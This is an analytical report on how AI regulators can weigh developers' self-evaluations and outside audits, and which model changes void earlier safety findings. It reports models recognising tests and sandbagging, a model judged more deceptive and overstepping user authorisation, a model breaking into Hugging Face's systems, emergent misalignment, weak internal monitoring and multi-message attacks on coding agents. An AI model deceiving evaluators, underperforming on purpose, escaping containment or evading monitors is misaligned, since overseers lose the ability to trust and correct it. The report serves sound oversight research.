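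The arrangement saves work, and the regulators like it enough to extend it, but this evidence does not establish that medicines are as safe as they would have been with duplicate inspections. A committee of the American National Academies looked at such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes and problems. Abdoo, an FDA official, agreed that the agency needed more than counts of inspections.

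The agreement probably works well. The inspectors are public officials whom the factories do not hire, and each side assessed the other before relying on it. Gujarat lacked both safeguards. The evidence does not support a firmer conclusion, because an inspection that nobody repeats cannot show what the first inspectors missed.

An AI regulator could avoid this gap by rechecking a random sample of the findings it accepts, including ones that nobody has questioned. After a few years it would know roughly how often it had been wrong to rely on them. Medicine regulators had not worked this out for their own reliance when Abdoo wrote.

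## How much weight can developers' own evaluations bear?

When an AI developer evaluates its own model, it chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean, whereas a factory owner in Gujarat had to hire someone else to measure the smoke. A regulator still can't ignore the developer's results, because for many risks nobody else has tested the current model. Larkfield's November report, for example, is the only up-to-date evidence on whether Larkfield 4 could help someone make a biological weapon.

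### From test scores to an argument

Developers usually start a self-evaluation by testing what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds they set in advance. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include practical tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can then request slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

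If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, staff write a second report about them. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk.

The developer then has to argue that this evidence, taken together, shows the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic bases the second claim partly on experience with its earlier models, so the new report relies on an older finding. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is an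 odd choice because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

Outsiders can repeat some of this work much more easily than the rest:

| Part of the self-evaluation | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| General ability tests | Often, with an ordinary customer account |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Only with the test questions and a version of the model that rarely refuses |
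| Attacks on the public product's safeguards | Yes, but a different team may get different results |
| Monitoring of models inside the company | No, but an outsider with access could inspect the logs and test the monitors |
| Claims about the effects of training | Rarely, because training costs so much, but an outsider could check the records |
| The judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable | An outsider can criticise the reasoning and reach a separate judgment |

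The second row matters most for catastrophic risks. OpenAI runs its tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. A regulator that repeated these tests through a customer account would get many refusals and learn more about the safeguards than about what the model can do without them.

### When developers test again

Each large developer has rules for when an earlier assessment no longer covers a model. The table summarises the main triggers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

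| Developer and version | Assesses again when | Lets the earlier result stand when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | A newly released model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes a report on all released models every three to six months. | A new release between reports does not meet that description |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | It plans to release a new frontier model, a change makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", or an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability | It fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below the danger threshold, and has no reason to suspect a significant gain |
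| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | It first releases a new frontier model, or a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | The later version lacks such gains, or the gains do not threaten that case |

Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Its regular reports must be current to within 30 days of publication, but it can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. A recent report can therefore contain less new testing than a reader would expect from its date.

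OpenAI's written triggers are the oldest of the three, and its practice has changed since they were written. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. A separate governance framework from May commits OpenAI to reconsider reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

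Google DeepMind works most like a financial auditor. After further training, staff use evidence such as general benchmarks to check whether the model's abilities have changed materially, and may run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. They repeat the full assessment only if the change is material. But a financial auditor must eventually retest a control even if nothing seems to have changed, while Google DeepMind's criterion for reassessing later versions sets no deadline for repeating the full assessment.

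None of the quoted triggers includes a number, and the developer decides whether a model has met them. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which is built on Gemini 4 Argon, and described it as its most capable model, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* reports that Google published no separate safety report for Carbon and linked to the existing one for the Gemini 4 family. Google may well have run new tests without publishing them, and it limited early access to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. But an outsider could not tell from the published documents whether Google had reassessed the model or decided it didn't need to.

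The rules would also differ in how they treat Larkfield 4. Larkfield has connected the model to scientific software since January. OpenAI's rules cover significant new features that make an old report inapplicable, so they might require a new assessment for the connection alone. Google DeepMind's test for later versions depends on gains in the model itself, so a developer could argue that new software around the model doesn't count. Under Anthropic's rules, the next regular report would have to cover Larkfield 4 in any case, but that report could be months away.

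### Would an auditor accept this work?

The international auditing standard ISA 610 requires external auditors to assess whether internal auditors are competent, objective and systematic. AI developers' evaluation teams would count as competent, because they include many of the people who know most about testing these models.

Developers' own evaluations do badly on objectivity. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and approve the report. The board normally sees a report after they have approved it. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees those leaders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique by frontierrisk, calls the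 framework's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version also omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The company's oversight trust can also demand a review. Anthropic has sought reviews without being required to, including the one in which METR found a conclusion inadequately supported.

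Setting alarm levels before a test is good practice, because staff can't move them after seeing a disappointing score. But deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes a lot of judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

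Lack of objectivity alone would prevent an external auditor from using a developer's self-evaluation under ISA 610, and an AI regulator should not accept one in place of an independent check. But the staff who write a developer's risk report do a job closer to that of a company's accounts department than that of its internal auditors. External auditors treat the accounts a company prepares as a set of claims to test, and a regulator should treat a self-evaluation the same way.

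### Giving developers an internal auditor

If evaluation teams are like a company's accounts department, many developers may have no equivalent of the internal auditors who check that department's work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone checks these companies' governance and internal controls as a whole. Most outside reviews cover particular model abilities or standard security certification.

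They propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's biggest risks, and the board would approve it. The team could examine three things:

- **The model.** Do the danger tests reflect what the model really does, and do its filters work under attack? This gives the most direct evidence, but the findings go out of date fastest, and the work is expensive and can delay releases.
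- **The systems around the model.** Could someone steal it, and would staff notice misuse? These controls change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors have many of the skills needed.
- **Governance.** Can the people responsible for safety block a release, and do warnings reach the board? These findings last longest and cost least.

Examining all three makes sense because weak governance can leave the results of a good model test unused, and sound governance can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing.

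Gomez and colleagues favour a team with an internal chief and some outside specialists. An entirely internal team keeps secrets better but may be less independent. Auditors who can read code and logs will find more, but each extra person with access adds to the security risk. Audits can also go out of date between releases. In 2025 their paper cited an estimate of about 110 days between major models. That pace would allow three releases between annual audits, and some developers now move faster.

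The paper proposes a design and does not test whether internal audit works at AI companies. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, and they were ineffective. The company would still employ the auditors, so a regulator would have to assess them before using their work, as bank examiners do. Even so, a finding deserves more weight if it reaches the board before the chief executive can soften it.

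The outside compliance audit that Anthropic has promised is narrower. It will take place about once a year and focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### Why a reassuring score can mislead

Suppose Larkfield's staff are honest and careful. Their good results could still be wrong for technical reasons.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would with a real customer, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model of that name recognised tests much more often, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. Anthropic says one limit of its August report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

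Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because the model can recognise it again. Evidence from ordinary work is more informative than another artificial test. According to Diario TI, Google reported that severe misalignment alerts fell by almost 80 per cent when its own programmers used Carbon for real work. But Google published no method, and the number of alerts depends on the monitor as well as the model, so alerts would also fall if the model's misbehaviour became harder to spot.

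Testers may also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. Suppose a model solves one hard step of an attack in 10 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries twenty times and can tell a right answer from a wrong one will succeed about 88 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. Better tools or more time to reason can also raise the model's success rate.

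In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It also admitted that its methods could not confidently predict how much larger a model could get before becoming dangerous, so it had relied on rough predictions. A developer needs to predict this to know how long an old result will stay safe to use.

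OpenAI accepts that any single attempt to measure a model's abilities gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A regulator should read all such results as lower bounds, because when testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the failure may reflect their own limits as well as the model's.

Training can also raise a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. A developer that finds bad behaviour in a test may train the model on similar cases and test it again. The score may rise only because the model has learned to handle those cases.

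*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. The researchers measured misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas and looked at separate audits of the models' behaviour. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results.

Training that looked less like the test worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

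Two models could get similar scores for very different reasons, and only one of them might behave well in a new situation. Some of the alignment training did carry over, so a regulator shouldn't conclude that such training is useless. But the regulator should ask what the developer trained the model on after first seeing a bad result. It should also keep some tests secret so that the developer can't train on anything close to them.

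### What developers know that outsiders don't

The argument for giving self-evaluations more weight is fairly strong. Developers can test a model months before release, examine how it changed during training and read records of how staff use it.

Developers have sometimes acted on what their own evaluations found. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests of a coming model, Astra, that it could not rule out the highest level of danger in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have outsiders test the model before release. A regulator that waited for those outside tests would have learned about the possible danger later.

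OpenAI also scrapped the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

Developers may be getting better at attacking their own safeguards too. Anthropic set a goal of finding as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. If that is right, a regulator that rejected internal attacks on principle would be ignoring some of the best evidence available. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, so a regulator should check the result before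 relying on it.

These examples show that self-evaluation can catch serious problems, but they don't show how many it misses. OpenAI had better access to its models than anyone else, yet in July 2026 one of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its most capable models.

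Commercial incentives also differ between risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as fairly routine, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers quickly notice when a coding assistant lies about its work, so a company has a business reason to fix it, but almost no customers would notice that a model had become slightly more useful for making a biological weapon. A developer's good record on fixing dishonest coding assistants is therefore weak evidence about how well it handles biological weapons risks.

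### Which claims can a regulator accept?

A regulator can sensibly accept a developer's claim after a spot check if a mistake would show up in a record or a repeated test. That covers claims such as:

- which version of the model staff tested, when, and with what tools
- the scores on automated tests
- who approved a release, and whether they followed the written procedure

If a tenth of Larkfield's reported scores were wrong, a regulator that reran thirty at random would catch at least one error about 96 per cent of the time. The regulator would need the same model version and settings that Larkfield used.

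A regulator can act on unfavorable results from a developer's own evaluations without waiting for confirmation. A developer has little reason to invent a failed safeguard, though it might exaggerate its model's abilities to impress investors. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the regulator can relax the precaution later.

Spot checks can't settle some other claims, because repeating a flawed test gives the same flawed answer. A regulator needs outside evidence for claims that:

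- a model cannot give serious help with a catastrophic attack
- its safeguards would stop a skilled and patient attacker
- it behaves as well in real use as it does in tests
- the remaining risk is acceptable

The developer's decision not to retest a changed model also belongs with these claims, and a regulator could easily overlook it because there is no test report. The regulator could require a list of every such decision, with reasons, and have outsiders fully test a few of the models, chosen at random.

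For Larkfield 4, the regulator could check the version numbers and rerun some automated tests within days. Before accepting the low rating for biological weapons, it would still need its own team of biologists to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse their requests.

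## What have outside evaluators of AI developers been able to check?

Before Larkfield's regulator hires its biologists, it should find out what outside teams have been able to check at real developers. In 2026 some evaluators saw much more than a customer could, including internal documents and data on unreleased models. But they worked on terms the developer had agreed to, which largely determined what they could check.

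### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels apply to the audit rather than the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
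|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with and without its filters, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
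| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of hardware | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating might work | Possibly late 2027 |

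The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are uncertain, and assume that significant investment begins soon.

Suppose Larkfield says it tested its biological filter thoroughly before releasing Larkfield 4. At AAL-1, an auditor would try some dangerous requests, read Larkfield's account of its own tests and mostly believe it. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of those tests, interview the people who approved the release, and confirm that customers get the same filter the auditor examined. At AAL-3, the auditor would have followed the release decision as Larkfield made it. At AAL-4, the auditor would investigate whether Larkfield had faked the logs, and could visit the data centre to inspect the machines.

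AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are much better at catching mistakes than fraud. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but not ones that take unusual skill to bring out. It also can't show whether staff do what the company's documents say. An AAL-2 audit can show this, at least in the areas the auditor samples, and it can reveal that a company published only its flattering results. A company could probably still hide a training run from either kind of audit.

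Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI. They admit that some other industries wouldn't count such a short engagement as an audit, but it is feasible and gives better evidence than self-assessment alone. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal because it relies less on a company's statements and covers the company as a whole. They don't recommend requiring AAL-3 or AAL-4 yet, since nobody knows how to do either properly. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Training a frontier model costs far more, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

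The November cyber test of Larkfield 4 would not reach even AAL-1, because the evaluator could not switch off the filters and saw no internal documents. A regulator should therefore ask which level an independent test reached.

An audit can also reach a respectable level and still commit the abstraction error of judging the whole company by one part. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines the best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. An auditor can make the same error about security by judging a company on its well-protected public interface when the servers that store the model are exposed. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. METR (2026) similarly argues in its June progress report that, for misalignment risks, periodic assessments of a whole company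 look much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release.

The levels are limited because each one combines the evaluation's length, access and assumptions, which can vary separately. An evaluator might have excellent access for only ten days, or years of access to everything except the one system that matters. A regulator should treat the level as a summary and ask about each factor individually.

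### METR agrees with Anthropic, for narrower reasons

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's October review of that argument is probably the clearest example so far of why a regulator has to read an evaluator's reasons as well as its conclusion.

Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly or to have severe misalignment that the company had missed. It also argued that its monitoring and other safeguards had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

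In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning much better than the facts it relied on.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

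A regulator who knew only that METR, an independent evaluator, had agreed with Anthropic could still make a serious mistake. The low rating depended mostly on the models not being very capable. If Anthropic released a much more capable model and the regulator carried the rating forward, the main reason for the rating would no longer hold. If METR had instead agreed because Anthropic's monitoring was excellent, the finding might have lasted longer, since a company can keep good monitoring when it changes models, though a more capable model may get past it.

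Anthropic's own report lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. There is also little time to notice such changes. ETV Bharat reported in November that, according to METR's analysis, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a description of how monitoring failed could help someone defeat it. But a careful outsider with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. A regulator should therefore ask to see the withheld material, or at least ask the evaluator whether it made the monitoring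 look better or worse.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and says it did not change any of its conclusions. The review is critical enough to show that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress bad news here. But a developer's veto makes a series of favourable reviews weaker evidence, because outsiders wouldn't see any reviews the developer had blocked.

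METR has sometimes had more evidence to work with. For an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, along with early results from unreleased evaluations. Anthropic also supplied redacted passages, a draft of its internal review and answers to questions. METR's reviews can therefore involve quite different amounts of checking, even at the same developer in the same year.

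### A low risk and a missed alarm

In November METR published a second review of the August report, covering the section on models automating research and development. METR had far better access than in October. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data as part of a larger study of how fast AI research is accelerating.

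METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed well before the danger is serious. A warning system that fails to detect the crossing is faulty even if catastrophic risk is still low.

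This review gives a regulator some reassurance that the models were not dangerous in July, but it should worry a regulator deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's thresholds in future. Anthropic's staff make a judgment about the threshold for every new model, and an outside team with deep access thought they might have judged it wrongly.

METR found that Anthropic's February case on automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, was inadequately supported. The regulator would have needed better evidence before relying on the claim, but METR's finding did not establish that Claude Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

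The terms of publication were also better in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This helps readers tell whether a redaction removed a minor detail, such as the name of an internal tool, or the main reason for a conclusion. In the second case, readers know they are relying on METR's word for the conclusion, and a regulator knows which passage to demand.

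### Working inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to have sensitive material checked without publishing it. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The six METR evaluators have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they report about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing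 what was removed.

Most other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A regulator most needs a frank outside opinion on this subject, so it is unfortunate that SecureBio has some of the weakest publication rights. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

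OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave. The two companies' terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
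| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI has brought in more organisations, so one is more likely to notice what another missed. But an agreed scope can leave gaps between the assessors' areas, and someone has to be responsible for finding them. In a group audit, the group auditor does this. A regulator relying on all four assessors would have to do it itself or pay someone else to.

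A request to delay publication is often harmless, for example when the developer needs two weeks to fix a security hole before it becomes public. But a three-month delay could mean that the public learns about a model's faults only after the developer has replaced it. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by requiring evaluators to send it their findings immediately, whatever they have agreed about publication.

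These arrangements go well beyond AAL-1, the highest level in practice in January. Even METR's falls short of AAL-3, at which the auditor can examine anything and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. A model's architecture could also matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that monitors can't read, an evaluator who couldn't see the design might not know to ask about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may. Anthropic has a plausible justification for withholding the architecture, which is among its most valuable secrets, but the regulator doesn't have to accept the same restriction on its own access.

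Embedding evaluators also has disadvantages. Brundage and colleagues say the company should not be able to observe the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare for them. METR's team works on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic could presumably see much of what the team looks up. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Neither problem outweighs the advantage of seeing internal systems directly.

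Outside researchers have also tested the systems that developers use to monitor AI agents inside the company, and have found gaps.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

METR's verdicts were useful largely because it published its reasons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should also publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was giving her own views.

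She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" for loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose control of AI systems. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and developers' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants outside teams to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for evidence for and against them.

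Cotra expects several benefits from publishing that evidence. Competing developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only a general opinion that things are fine, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly or was just being friendly to the company.

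Cotra does disagree with Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to verify developers' claims, but less than it first appears. Many claims are already precise enough to audit, such as that a named official approved a release or that the company reran a test after changing the model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, not just validate the company's. Cotra's argument applies mainly to the overall conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, and there she seems to be right. For example, even where METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk in its October review, Anthropic's methods did not let METR confidently rule out misalignment.

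The main argument against publishing evidence is that rivals can read it too, which is the argument Sam McCandlish made for Anthropic's redactions. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

A regulator could ask METR for the prompts and code in confidence, rerun part of the analysis and publish whether it got the same answer. That would give outsiders some assurance about the unpublished part without giving anyone instructions to copy. The regulator would need people who could run the analysis.

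### Who pays, and who is left to do the work?

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it, and the Gujarat experiment showed how much damage that can do. Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules at higher assurance levels. At AAL-1, they ask for ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they add disclosed terms, income from more than one source, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

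Donations are one alternative, and METR seeks them. But an evaluator that takes no fees can still need the developer's goodwill, because it has much less to evaluate without access. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but it also chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, and that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Changing who pays would not solve this problem. A regulator could deal with both payment and selection by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the developer, much as Britain's financial regulators can.

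A regulator would have few evaluators to choose from. METR appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements. A team that has seen two companies' safeguards can tell when one is unusually weak, but if METR's methods miss a problem, regulators may accept the same mistake about both companies. Brundage and colleagues note that shared auditors also raise concerns about secrets passing between competitors. For AAL-4, they want several teams that the companies did not select together and that share no dependencies. That seems a long way off when the same few organisations keep appearing in these arrangements.

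Stricter independence rules could make the shortage worse at first. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a developer, so a two-year waiting period would keep out some of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a lead auditor hire specialists, so that one organisation needn't be expert in biology, computer security and corporate governance. They also want an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. Both would take time to set up, and accreditation alone can't create skilled people.

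Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine other regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the risk is large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to verify. They would leave audits of governance and security, and tests through an ordinary interface, largely to private auditors under public oversight.

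This division makes the most sense for biological weapons. A proper test may leave a record of answers that would help an attacker, and few governments would want several private firms to hold it. A public institute also doesn't rely on the developer for future business, although it may need the developer's cooperation if no law compels access.

The obstacle is a lack of staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for this work, many more than the European AI Office's safety unit has. For now, a regulator would have to reserve its own testers for the most dangerous subjects and use private evaluators for most of the rest. In Larkfield's case, the regulator could ask the government institute that tested the model in January to test it again, since that team already has the questions and knows its earlier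 results.

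## Which changes to an AI model end reliance on an earlier finding?

Developers change their models and products constantly, so the institute that tested Larkfield 4 in January could not repeat its work after every change. Most changes undermine some findings but not others. European and American laws set their own thresholds for when a change requires a new assessment, but a regulator must also work out which of its existing findings the change affects.

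### Seven kinds of change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and they largely determine how it responds. The developer adds filters, written instructions and agent software (often called a harness) that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. The developer can change the weights or any of these additions, and can also change who uses the model and for what.

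| Change | Findings it threatens | Findings it usually leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| A new model with new weights | Nearly everything about what the model can do and how it behaves | Who can block a release, and how well the company guards its servers |
| Further training of the same model | Refusals, honesty and abilities, sometimes far from the subject of the training | Governance and server security |
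| New tools, instructions or agent software | What the model can accomplish, and whether it stays within its permissions | What it knows without tools |
| Altered filters | How hard the public product is to misuse | Ability tests with the filters off |
| Wider access | How much harm a known weakness could do, and whether staff can keep up with alerts | Ability tests |
| Released weights | Everything about filters, bans, monitoring and theft | Ability tests, but only as a lower bound |
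| New internal uses | Whether the model could sabotage research or avoid monitoring inside the company | Tests of the public product's filters |

Even a finding that is still accurate may support a weaker conclusion than it did before. Suppose an auditor found that nobody could copy Larkfield 4's weights without two employees' approval. If Larkfield trains a successor and keeps it on the same servers under the same rules, the finding is still accurate. But if the new model is more dangerous, it will attract thieves with greater skill, and the protection that was enough for Larkfield 4 may not be enough for its successor.

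Wider access has a similar effect. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, it will miss about one every five months in a trial that attracts 200 such requests a month. In a public launch that attracts 200,000 a month, the same filter will miss about 200 a month.

Larkfield could never take back released weights. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model without filters and train it to stop refusing. Even without a release, attackers can partly reproduce the model by training a second model on its answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. A test that finds no problems with Larkfield's filters is therefore no evidence that an imitation running on someone else's computers is safe.

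A change can make unfavourable findings outdated as well as favourable ones. OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is useful for training imitations. The attackers' average success rate fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. But OpenAI had changed both the model and the safeguards, so the comparison does not show how well the new safeguards would protect a different model.

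### How much can a small change do?

Training on a narrow subject can change behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. A regulator who knew only that a developer had "updated the model's coding" would have had no reason to repeat tests of the model's behaviour on other subjects.

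Instructions can also change behaviour a lot without any training. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built forty programming projects in which an instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a feature to each project, for 320 runs. Without further guidance, they followed the existing code in only 4.2 per cent of their choices. Adding one sentence that gave the code priority raised that to 91.4 per cent. The study tested programming conventions, not safety, but the same kind of file can set rules for what an agent may delete or whom it may contact.

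Stronger instructions have also improved safety, though unevenly. *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (Muller, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh strengthened the security instructions given to coding agents. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48 per cent to 2.60 per cent, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 46.88 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent. A regulator who saw only the single-message result would think the instructions had nearly solved the problem.

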